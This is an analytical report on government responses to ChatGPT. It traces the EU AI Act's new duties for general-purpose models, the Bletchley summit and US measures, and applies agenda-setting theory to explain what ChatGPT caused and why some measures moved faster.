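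The summit was organised in haste. The government announced the venue and month only on 24 August, 69 days before the opening, in a release that Bletchley Park (2023) also published. Vice President Harris confirmed her attendance six days before the summit, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had not yet confirmed hers. Gill asked whether Britain could lead the world towards a common position before it had settled its own. Academics quoted by the Science Media Centre saw little focus on agreed limits. One noted that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, but seemed content to let them keep doing so.

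Martin replied that deadlines make bureaucracies act, including large technology companies. He also thought the event was closer to a conference than a "summit", a word that suggested exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning. The American announcements that week partly support his first point. Many journalists wrote that Biden's order had upstaged Sunak, but Martin suggested that the British event had pushed the United States to act. The event may have affected the timing, although the White House had been working on the order since at least July and would surely have issued one anyway.

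The short agenda was probably most damaging on the issues that participants disagreed about most. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Perrigo that there had not been enough time to find common ground on whether developers should release powerful models openly for anyone to download and modify. Many of those she spoke to wanted something between fully open and fully closed release, but they disagreed on what that should involve.

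## How was the EU AI Act rewritten to cover ChatGPT?

The governments at Bletchley agreed only on a declaration, while the European Union was writing binding rules for the same kind of model. In 2023 the European Parliament and the Council added rules for the models behind chatbots to the AI Act, which was already in progress, and they reached a political deal on 8 December (day 373).

### A law about uses

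The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, began in 2018 by asking 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers for advice. In 2020, officials decided to regulate how people used AI rather than the underlying technology, which they considered neither good nor bad in itself, according to a Deccan Herald report from the week of the final talks.

The April 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions and policing, if the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) met a list of requirements. Chatbot providers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and most other software carried no new duties. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, explains that the final law kept this "risk-based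 approach".

A system's level of risk depended mainly on its "intended purpose", the use the provider named in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company selling a program for ranking job applicants would have had to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and make human oversight possible. The EU regulates many ordinary products in a similar way, and this works well enough when the maker knows what the product is for.

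OpenAI's models had no specific purpose. A customer could use one to write poems or build it into recruitment software. In the second case, the customer would have become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for training data it had never seen. OpenAI, which had the data, would have had almost no obligations to the authorities. Writing for the research programme AlgoSoc, the academics Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos doubted that anyone could sort such systems into high-risk and no-risk categories or predict their future risks. They thought duties should apply before anyone used a model in a high-risk area, because the developer had to consider safety, and above all the quality of the data, from the start.

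Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised the Commission on the proposal, told reporters that he had returned a draft with 20 pages of comments. He said the list of high-risk applications left out ChatGPT and most other AI systems. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, nevertheless called the proposal "future-proof".

### The gap was known before ChatGPT

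The Deccan Herald describes EU policymakers as blindsided by ChatGPT and quotes Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying it revealed a "blind spot". This is a fair description of the 2021 proposal, but the member states had been discussing the gap for a year when ChatGPT came out.

Slovenia held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in the second half of 2021 and presented the first article on general-purpose AI on 30 November, exactly a year before ChatGPT's release. In a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenians explained that a developer might have little or no influence over whether a system built with its technology complied with the law, so they proposed exempting the developer. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*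 (2021) reproduces their reasoning that general-purpose AI had no intended purpose, so selling it should not trigger any duties. Whoever put it to a regulated use would count as the provider.

France took over in January 2022 and reversed this. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), defined general-purpose AI by examples that included question answering and translation, which fits ChatGPT fairly well. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy. The draft left out the requirements on record-keeping and human oversight, and exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. A developer could also avoid the duties by ruling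 out every high-risk use in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The Czech presidency kept the duties in principle but postponed them. Under its text, the Commission would specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose AI within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. It would do so after a consultation and an impact assessment, in an implementing act, which is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the member states' supervision. The member states' ambassadors agreed on the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, according to the Council of the EU's note to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* adds that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. ChatGPT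 came out twelve days after the ambassadors' agreement, and ministers adopted the text as the Council's position on 6 December (day 6).

Waiting would have let the Commission write the detailed rules with newer models in mind and change them later without reopening the whole Act. But the Act came into force only in August 2024, so the Commission could have taken until February 2026 to produce rules for a type of product that tens of millions of people had tried by January 2023.

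### Text generators on the high-risk list

The Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it could still respond to ChatGPT. Two of its committees shared responsibility for the bill, and each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts a position and negotiates it with the other parties. The rapporteurs were Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat.

On 6 February 2023 (day 68) they circulated a new version of the high-risk list. It included AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, which relied on the Brussels news site Euractiv. A week later Grady (2023), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called this a "sloppy addition" and accused the EU of panicking.

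The idea was apparently older than ChatGPT. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, an article posted on LinkedIn, traces it to amendments 3237 and 3238, which Tudorache, Benifei and their colleagues had proposed in committee. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, dates Tudorache's committee amendments to 13 June 2022, 170 days before ChatGPT's release. The rapporteurs may well have pushed the idea harder because of ChatGPT.

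The wording was also narrower than press reports suggested. It covered systems intended to produce complex text, such as news or scientific articles, that would falsely appear to be written by a human. Tudorache's version exempted text that a person had reviewed and for which somebody in the EU was legally or editorially responsible. The LinkedIn author concluded that ChatGPT was clearly out of scope because its users know they are talking to a machine. That seems right for conversations, but a user can put ChatGPT's answer in an article under their own name, and it is less clear how the amendments would have applied to a developer that expected this.

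A more basic weakness of the proposal was that it still classified a use, text generation, even though the same model could do many things. Tudorache told Reuters in early 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024, *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*). This is hard to reconcile with the Deccan Herald's statement that, before ChatGPT's release, he had argued for covering the new models, unless he meant only that the Act would not deal with everything such models produce.

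### From text generators to foundation models

In March the rapporteurs took another approach, drafting separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI, outside the high-risk list. In April they distinguished general-purpose AI systems from foundation models and proposed stricter rules for foundation models, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. A foundation model here is the trained model itself, such as GPT-3.5, while a general-purpose AI system is a product like ChatGPT that people can use for many tasks. The distinction let the Parliament place duties on the company that trained the model, regardless of how its customers later used it.

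Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 26 April (day 147) that the rapporteurs had deleted the entry on general-purpose AI from the high-risk list. The political groups reached a deal the next day. The two committees approved the text on 11 May (day 162) by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June (day 196) by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The new rules stood in Article 28b of the amendments, which the EU's Official Journal later published as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Before putting a foundation model on the market, a developer would have had to:

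- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those that remained;
- use only training data that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit its use of energy and other resources;
- give companies that built on the model the documentation they needed to comply with the Act;
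- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to tell people that AI had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Wolff and colleagues find these rules confused. The Parliament said it was not treating foundation models as high-risk, yet it imposed much the same duties as for high-risk systems, in vaguer terms. It also defined a foundation model by both the breadth of its training data and the generality of its uses, though a simple model may have many uses and a very complex one only one. They suspect that worry about copyright explains the emphasis on training data.

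The second criticism matters less in practice, because the models with the widest range of uses in 2023 were also among the largest and hardest to interpret. The first is more serious, because a company can test a medical device against its purpose, but nobody can test a language model against everything people might ask of it. A developer would have had to decide for itself which risks to democracy were "reasonably foreseeable", and a regulator might have disagreed after the model was on sale.

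### Three governments ask for self-regulation

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in a series of closed meetings called a trilogue. The Council had adopted rules for general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and wanted the details to be set later. The Parliament wanted the Act itself to include rules for the underlying models.

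Negotiators made slow progress on this. According to a preparatory note by the Council of the EU, officials had prepared only "landing zones", or possible areas of agreement, and no draft wording for the fourth meeting, in late October. Spain, which now held the Council presidency, suggested light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first. They argued that the risks came from how AI is used and that rules for models contradicted the Act's approach.

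Their argument had merit, since the Commission had reasoned the same way in 2020. They also had an economic interest. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both governments feared that strict rules would hold such companies back. Their opposition mattered because the three countries have almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the Act in the Council.

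Members of the Parliament answered that a law without rules for the models would be ineffective. Another objection to self-regulation was that companies using the models in hiring or medicine would still have had to meet the high-risk requirements, even if developers had no enforceable duty to share information with them. Many of those companies were small European firms too.

The Spanish presidency put a compromise to the ambassadors on 28 November (day 363), eight days before the last round of talks. The compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), used the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what the Parliament had called a foundation model. Every developer would have to evaluate its model, document it, respect copyright and make AI-generated content detectable. Developers of models with "systemic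 risk", meaning risks to society as a whole from unusually strong capabilities, would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, an option that partly reflected what the three governments wanted.

The presidency proposed two tests for systemic risk. The first was a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same number President Biden had used in his order four weeks earlier. The second was 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting either test would apparently have required the developer to notify the Commission.

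Negotiators met on Wednesday 6 December and reached a deal late on Friday evening. They had talked for 32 hours by the time Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, went to press that Friday. It reported that they had cleared up several points on Thursday but were still divided over prohibited practices, so foundation models were not the only difficult subject.

### The two tiers

The deal kept the Spanish structure but lowered the threshold. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training content.

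Models whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are freely available are exempt from some of these duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft that negotiators were using on the first day of the final talks, already contained such an exemption. The EU thus at least partly answered the question of open models, which the delegates at Bletchley had left unresolved a month earlier.

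A developer whose model poses systemic risk has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-team tests);
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Accounts of the deal differ on which models the energy reporting duty covered. Wolff and colleagues, following the Parliament's press release, list reports on energy efficiency as a duty for models with systemic risk, whereas Christodorescu and colleagues describe information on energy consumption as a duty for all models. The final text included energy consumption in the technical documentation that the lower tier requires.

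The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Wolff and colleagues wrongly explain this figure as a measure of a processor's speed. The threshold is about 32 times the total for GPT-3 and a tenth of Biden's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the upper tier based on criteria such as its number of parameters and business users, so the Spanish test of 10,000 users survived as one of several criteria.

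GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, would probably have fallen into the lower tier. Wolff and colleagues cite press reports that training it took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside researchers estimate roughly 2 × 10²⁵. If they are right, the final threshold puts GPT-4 in the upper tier, while the compute test in the Spanish draft would not have.

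The table compares the four main texts as they would have applied to a company like OpenAI.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The intended use | A possible high-risk use | Releasing a foundation model | Releasing a general-purpose AI model; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Tell people they are talking to a machine | High-risk requirements in adapted form | Manage risks, check data, test, document and register the model | Document the model and respect copyright; in the upper tier, also test it and reduce risks |
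| Where the details are | No rules specific to such models | A later Commission act | The Act itself | The Act and codes of practice |
| Way out for the developer | Naming no high-risk use | Ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith | None for commercial models | Showing that a large model poses no systemic risk, which removes only the extra duties |

### Faster rules or a delayed law?

Amending a law already under negotiation clearly saved time. The Commission had needed almost three years to get from its first meeting of experts to a proposal, and Parliament and Council needed another 961 days to agree on it. If the EU had started a separate law on foundation models in December 2022 and worked at the same speed, it would not have had a proposal by the time of the deal. Instead, the rapporteurs could add an article to the AI Act in the spring and have Parliament's approval by June. They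 could also borrow much of what they needed, such as technical documentation and risk management, from the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

But the EU could use this advantage in 2023 partly because its Parliament had fallen behind schedule in 2022. The Council had settled its text before ChatGPT came out and could not easily reopen it, so the Parliament had to supply the new rules. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Discusses AI Act With Agreement in Sight* gives the plan from the spring of 2022, under which the committees would vote in late October and the full Parliament in November, the month of ChatGPT's release. If the Parliament had kept to that plan, it might also have settled its text too early to cover ChatGPT.

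This also weakens the claim that ChatGPT delayed the Act. By 25 November 2022, five days before the release, the Council already expected the committee vote in the first quarter of 2023, two to five months later than planned. Members had proposed more than 3,300 amendments, few of which can have concerned chatbots. In early 2023 the law firm Bird & Bird, in *Artificial intelligence*, expected the committees to vote by the end of March and the full Parliament between 17 and 20 April. The committees voted 41 days after the end of March, and the full Parliament voted 55 days after 20 April. Even if ChatGPT caused all of this delay, it held up the Parliament by less than two months. It probably did not cause all of it, because the parties were also arguing over facial recognition and the monitoring of private messages that spring.

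It is harder to say how much negotiating time ChatGPT took up in the autumn. Foundation models occupied much of the negotiators' attention in November. *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, a post on the industry blog Project DISCO, complained that this left little time for other questions, such as which biometric systems to ban. The blog's sponsors had an interest in softer bans, but the complaint was reasonable, since negotiators were still arguing about prohibitions on the last day.

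There is better evidence for the charge that the drafting was hurried. Eight days before the final talks, the Spanish draft still had a placeholder for the definition of "downstream provider", although the rules depended on what developers owed such companies. Within another ten days, the compute threshold had fallen to a tenth of its previous value. Officials still had to turn the political agreement into legal text after the talks. The law firm Schoenherr's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reproduces a version dated 21 January, 44 days after the deal.

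Wolff and colleagues had feared that excitement over ChatGPT would lead to hasty rules that raised costs without reducing risks. But some of the haste had other causes. The three governments raised their main objection only in November, and Parliament was due for elections in June 2024, so negotiators who failed to reach a deal in December risked leaving the Act to their successors. The drafters also let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, which limits the damage a badly chosen number could do.

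## How much of the response did ChatGPT cause, and why were some measures faster than others?

On 18 November 2022, the ambassadors of the EU's member states agreed on duties for general-purpose AI. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier, most people would now think the agreement was a response to it. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of what ChatGPT caused. It also helps to ask whether each measure was under way before the release, whether its content changed afterwards, and whether the people who made it credit ChatGPT.

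| Measure | Under way before ChatGPT? | Did the content change afterwards? | Do its makers credit ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework, January 2023 | Yes, a draft was circulating | Probably little, since the final text followed within nine weeks | No known claim |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, July 2023 | Only related rules, on synthetic media | Yes, new duties on training data and output | Not publicly |
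| EU AI Act, deal in December 2023 | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, duties for the models themselves | Yes, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators does |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Only related guidelines, the Blueprint | Yes, reports on the largest models | In part |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | No | Yes, British policy added severe risks from frontier AI | They mostly cite frontier AI and experts' warnings |

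The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would probably have looked much the same without ChatGPT. In China, ChatGPT may have been an indirect cause of new rules. The regulator had just finished rules that covered chatbots in principle, and might not have written another set so soon if Baidu and Alibaba had not been launching rivals to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT changed what the AI Act contained, but the EU would have passed such a law anyway. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, writes that the release made a known gap "politically impossible to ignore". His employer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk helped shape the rules for general-purpose models and has reason to present them as a success,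 but the successive drafts support his account. Without ChatGPT, the EU might well have kept the Council's solution and left the details to the Commission.

There is some evidence that ChatGPT had less influence in Brussels than this suggests. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how the European Parliament's documents portrayed AI between 2020 and 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their findings from Goldmann's German research institute, CAIS, reports that the underlying narrative hardly changed after ChatGPT. Throughout the period, members described AI as something politicians could govern and called for coordinated regulation. This is compatible with the rewriting of the Act, because members who already believed in regulating AI could extend the law to another kind of product without changing their views.

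The evidence that ChatGPT caused the executive order is mixed. Much of the order continued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which predated ChatGPT, but the duty to report on the largest models was new. Biden's aides recalled showing him ChatGPT, but Buchanan, his AI adviser, said the technology had been a priority since 2021.

The Bletchley summit is the measure least likely to have happened without the events of that winter and spring. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, counts it among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, along with the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, the officials behind the summit and the Hiroshima process justified both by citing the rise of "frontier AI". The term covers ChatGPT's successors at least as much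 as ChatGPT itself.

Officials' accounts call for some caution. In *During Disaster*, a study of the politics of COVID-19, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out that calling an event unforeseeable shifts the blame from people to chance. A politician who says ChatGPT took everyone by surprise also excuses the gaps in the earlier draft. Tudorache's remark about a "blind spot" in the AI Act may be an example, since the member states already knew of the gap.

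The answer also depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Altman had expected another developer to build a chatbot on OpenAI's model. If he was right, a similar product might have appeared some months later, in which case ChatGPT mainly affected when governments responded.

### GPT-4, the open letters and the companies

GPT-4 is the hardest other possible cause to rule out, because most government action came after its release on day 104. Before then, ChatGPT had led to a resolution in Congress (day 57) and perhaps encouraged the Parliament's rapporteurs to put text generators on their high-risk list (day 68). Neither became law. The reporting duty in Biden's order and the upper tier of the AI Act both concern models stronger than the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably did more to get politicians' attention, while GPT-4 probably did more to persuade them that the technology was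 still improving quickly.

In the month GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. AI researchers and company executives signed it, but no government adopted the pause. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) credits the initiative to the physicist Max Tegmark. It also describes the reply from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors at the DAIR Institute, who argued that people should concentrate on concrete short-term risks, such as job losses, disinformation and biased systems.

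A second text followed on 30 May (day 181), a single sentence in which researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no specific measures, which presumably made it easier to sign. It came too late to explain the Italian order, the Chinese draft, the White House's meeting with chief executives or the vote in the Parliament's committees.

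Warnings of this kind had their clearest effect in Britain. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. But Sunak's joint statement with the three executives came six days before the extinction statement, so the extinction statement probably did not start his interest, though it may have helped him justify the summit. In Washington, the pause letter and GPT-4 both came out in the weeks when AI became a priority, so the dates cannot distinguish their effects.

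The letters did not dominate the debate everywhere. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, the kind Gebru had wanted people to discuss. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it suggests that public discussion of AI in 2023 was not all about extinction.

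Company lobbying seems to have affected the content of measures more than their existence. Best and colleagues summarise a study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith of how companies and other organisations outside government viewed the AI Act. All accepted that AI needed some regulation. Businesses criticised rules that might hold back innovation, to a degree that depended on the strength of their country's AI industry. This is consistent with what happened in autumn 2023, when France and Germany, each with a promising developer, asked for self-regulation.

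Individual leaders are another possible explanation for the response, but something had to interest them first. Biden's aides demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the Oval Office, so his attention was partly an effect of the release. Sunak's personality probably mattered more. Another prime minister could have read the same warnings and left the March white paper unchanged.

### Kingdon's three streams

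These causes are compatible if each supplied something the others lacked. The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of this kind in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his theory to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist separately and combine unpredictably.

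Kingdon distinguished three "streams" that run through politics at the same time:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, because of statistics, experience with existing programmes or a striking event.
- In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often without much public attention. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, lists technical feasibility, cost and agreement with prevailing values among the things that decide which proposals survive.
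- The politics stream consists of the parties in power, interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

A policy window opens when somebody can join a recognised problem to an available solution at a politically favourable moment. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". The window usually closes soon, so they need a proposal ready.

The theory describes the AI Act fairly well. Officials had already drafted duties when ChatGPT made the problem obvious, and the Parliament was still writing its position. Congress had the problem and a favourable mood, but no proposal that members agreed on.

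The streams theory explains past cases more easily than it predicts new ones, because once a law passes, one can always say that the streams met. It does make one claim that this case could have disproved, which is that attention alone produces little. Senators paid a great deal of attention to AI in 2023 but passed no general law on it.

### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

Kingdon called the striking events in the problem stream "focusing events". He used the term loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, wanted a concept he could measure, and studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote in full, has five parts, and ChatGPT fits some better than others.

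| Part of the definition | Does ChatGPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| The event is sudden | Yes for the public, though developers had used a close relative of the model for months |
| It is relatively rare | Probably, since companies release AI products constantly but few spread like this |
| It is harmful or reveals the possibility of future harm | Only the second, and it revealed possible benefits too |
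| The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community | Hardly, because the possible harms were scattered across society |
| Policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously | Yes, though senior officials took months to make it a priority |

ChatGPT can count as a focusing event without having caused a disaster, because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal possible harm. The fourth part of the definition, that the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, is harder to meet. An oil spill damages a particular coastline, and its victims can organise. With ChatGPT, teachers worried about essays, illustrators about copyright and security officials about weapons, and these groups did not want the same law.

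An event can transform the agenda without meeting the definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland himself, concluded that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event because it came on slowly, experts had expected a pandemic and it had no particular location. Yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the American media. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows seldom open after a single event and instead open as experience accumulates. This fits the first half of 2023, when governments did fairly little after ChatGPT alone and much more after GPT-4, the data leak and the pause letter.

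ChatGPT probably fits Kingdon's idea of a "symbol" better than Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, an expensive machine that came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he described as a work in progress, quotes Kingdon's view that such symbols reinforce something people already vaguely sense. Many officials in 2022 vaguely sensed that AI was advancing, and ChatGPT gave them an example they could try for themselves. Birkland would stop calling symbols focusing events because they are hard to tie to a time and place. ChatGPT has an exact release date, so it falls somewhere between a symbol and a focusing event as Birkland defines it.

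Birkland also argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create policy by themselves. ChatGPT strengthened a law already in progress in Brussels but did not break the deadlock in Congress. DeLeo and colleagues offer one explanation for such failures when they discuss school shootings, which often capture attention without leading to new policy. On contentious subjects, they write, advocates may flood the debate with their own versions of the problem and the solution. Similarly, senators raised many unrelated concerns at the Senate hearing with Altman.

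### What studies of AI policy add

Before ChatGPT, the US federal government's documents on AI strategy seldom mentioned protests, scandals or disasters. Schiff studied 63 of these documents, published between 2016 and 2020 and totalling some 2,300 pages, and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. He classed protests, scandals and disasters as "transformative" events, and those concerning matters such as geopolitics, adoption by industry or technical progress as "traditional". Nearly 96 per cent of the events were traditional. Only ten documents mentioned a transformative event, although the press had covered wrongful arrests and biased hiring software in those years.

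Schiff's results suggest that the lack of a disaster limited the response to ChatGPT less than Birkland's theory implies. Federal officials had mostly passed over the scandals and written about technical advances and foreign competition, and ChatGPT was an American technical advance that China wanted to match. However, Schiff coded everything himself and defined an event more loosely than Birkland did, and agencies may leave events that influenced them out of their reports. Schiff also found that officials hardly mentioned the warnings of famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. By June 2023, a British prime minister was citing similar warnings in a speech. This comparison is only suggestive because the countries differ, but ChatGPT may have made politicians more willing to believe experts they had previously ignored.

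Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, call generative AI a focusing event, but they focus on what it did for companies. Using Kingdon's framework, they argue that ChatGPT's release and the rapid spread of generative AI further concentrated power in the largest technology firms. In their view, these firms influence every stream, mainly in their own interest, and are at the centre of an additional "technology stream". NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools it shapes the rules*, a feature from Taeihagh's university, reports that a 2026 follow-up study calls the firms "super policy entrepreneurs". Taeihagh adds that public backlash can still stop them.

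This explanation is persuasive for the White House and Britain, where officials depended on companies for knowledge and access. It works less well for the AI Act, which put legal duties on the same companies, and for the Italian order, which OpenAI had no part in shaping. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. In 2023, several of the companies arguably did both by calling for regulation in general and resisting particular rules.

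### Five possible causes of speed

The measures also took different lengths of time. The table compares seven cases on five possible causes of this difference and gives the day each measure was complete or, for the AI Act, politically agreed.

| Measure | Draft in hand? | Existing legal power? | A leader's attention? | Company consent needed? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order (day 120) | No | Yes | Only the authority's president | No | The authority's board, afterwards |
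| Chinese rules (day 225) | Related rules | Yes | Politburo, during the consultation | No | Possibly any of the seven bodies that issued them |
| Voluntary commitments (day 233) | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Each company, for itself |
| Executive Order 14110 (day 334) | Blueprint, for part of it | Yes, though disputed | Yes | No | Nobody formally, but some 50 agencies had tasks in it |
| Bletchley Declaration (day 336) | No | Not needed | Yes | No | Each government, for itself |
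| AI Act deal (day 373) | Yes | No, it was a new law | No single leader | No | Parliament, or a minority of governments |
| General law on frontier AI in Congress (none) | No agreed text | No, it would be a new law | Yes, Schumer's | No | Committees, 41 senators or the president |

The best-supported explanation for why some measures were faster is that they relied on existing legal powers, as all three binding measures of the first year did. Former advisers to the Federal Trade Commission similarly argued for the AI Now Institute that policymakers did not have to start from scratch on AI. But the Italian case shows that an existing power is not enough by itself. The Garante's emergency order was faster because the regulator could act provisionally, while its fine under the same regulation came 583 days later.

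The number of bodies able to block a measure also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of existing legal power. Legislatures usually delegate a power to one official or agency, so few bodies could block the measures that rested on existing law. California offers a partial check because it had fewer obstacles than Congress. It passed a law on frontier developers, but took almost three years. New statutes apparently take a long time even where one party controls the legislature and the governorship.

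A measure can also gain opponents while it is delayed. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 American state legislators around the beginning of 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Members of both parties often cooperated at first, partly because AI did not yet belong to either side. They had fewer chances to cooperate as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties and as lobbyists coordinated better. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited to the survey took part, so the case studies are probably the better evidence. If the pattern also holds for Congress, the months that Schumer spent on his forums made cooperation between the parties less likely.

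Having a draft already seems to save time on a given text without making a long text quicker than a short one. The AI Act had the most complete draft of the six measures, but it was the last to reach agreement. It was also the longest and most demanding text, and a separate EU law on foundation models would have taken even longer.

A leader's attention was neither necessary nor sufficient for action. The Garante acted without the head of government's involvement, and Schumer led the Senate majority but still got no law passed. Attention probably mattered most at the start, when it affected how soon the White House and Downing Street began serious work. Company consent helped governments get voluntary promises, but the binding measures didn't require it.

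Seven cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed. Five causes that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations do not appear among the seven cases. The table also omits how much each text required, which was very little for the Bletchley Declaration. Six of the seven cases are measures that governments completed or at least agreed on. A proper test would include countries where people used ChatGPT just as much and the government did nothing.

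The White House and Congress offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They were in the same city, faced the same technology and companies, and both noticed ChatGPT early, so it is hard to attribute their different outcomes to the technology or to a lack of attention. Biden could use an existing statute and sign the order alone, while Congress had to draft a new text and get many people to agree to it. The comparison cannot show which of these advantages mattered more.

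## How long before the measures affected developers, and which of them lasted?

Nothing changed for OpenAI on the day Biden signed his order or the day negotiators in Brussels reached their deal. A measure affects a developer when somebody sends the developer a demand, tests its model or can fine it. In the table, the implementation lag runs from the adoption of each measure to the first such effect that is reasonably well documented.

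| Measure | Adopted | First practical effect on a developer | Lag (days) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian emergency order | Day 120 | OpenAI reopens ChatGPT with new notices and an opt-out, day 149 | 29 | Ban lifted; changes made |
| Chinese rules | Day 225 | Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the public after official approval, day 274 | 49 | In force |
| Voluntary commitments | Day 233 | No clear date | Unknown | Never enforceable |
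| Executive Order 14110 | Day 334 | Compulsory survey of developers, day 422 | 88 | Revoked on day 782 |
| British institute | Day 336 | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, day 568 | 232 | Active under a new name |
| US institute | Day 336 | Testing agreements with two developers, day 638 | 302 | Active under a new name |
| EU AI Act | Day 538 | Duties on new general-purpose models, day 976 | 438 | In force; other parts postponed |

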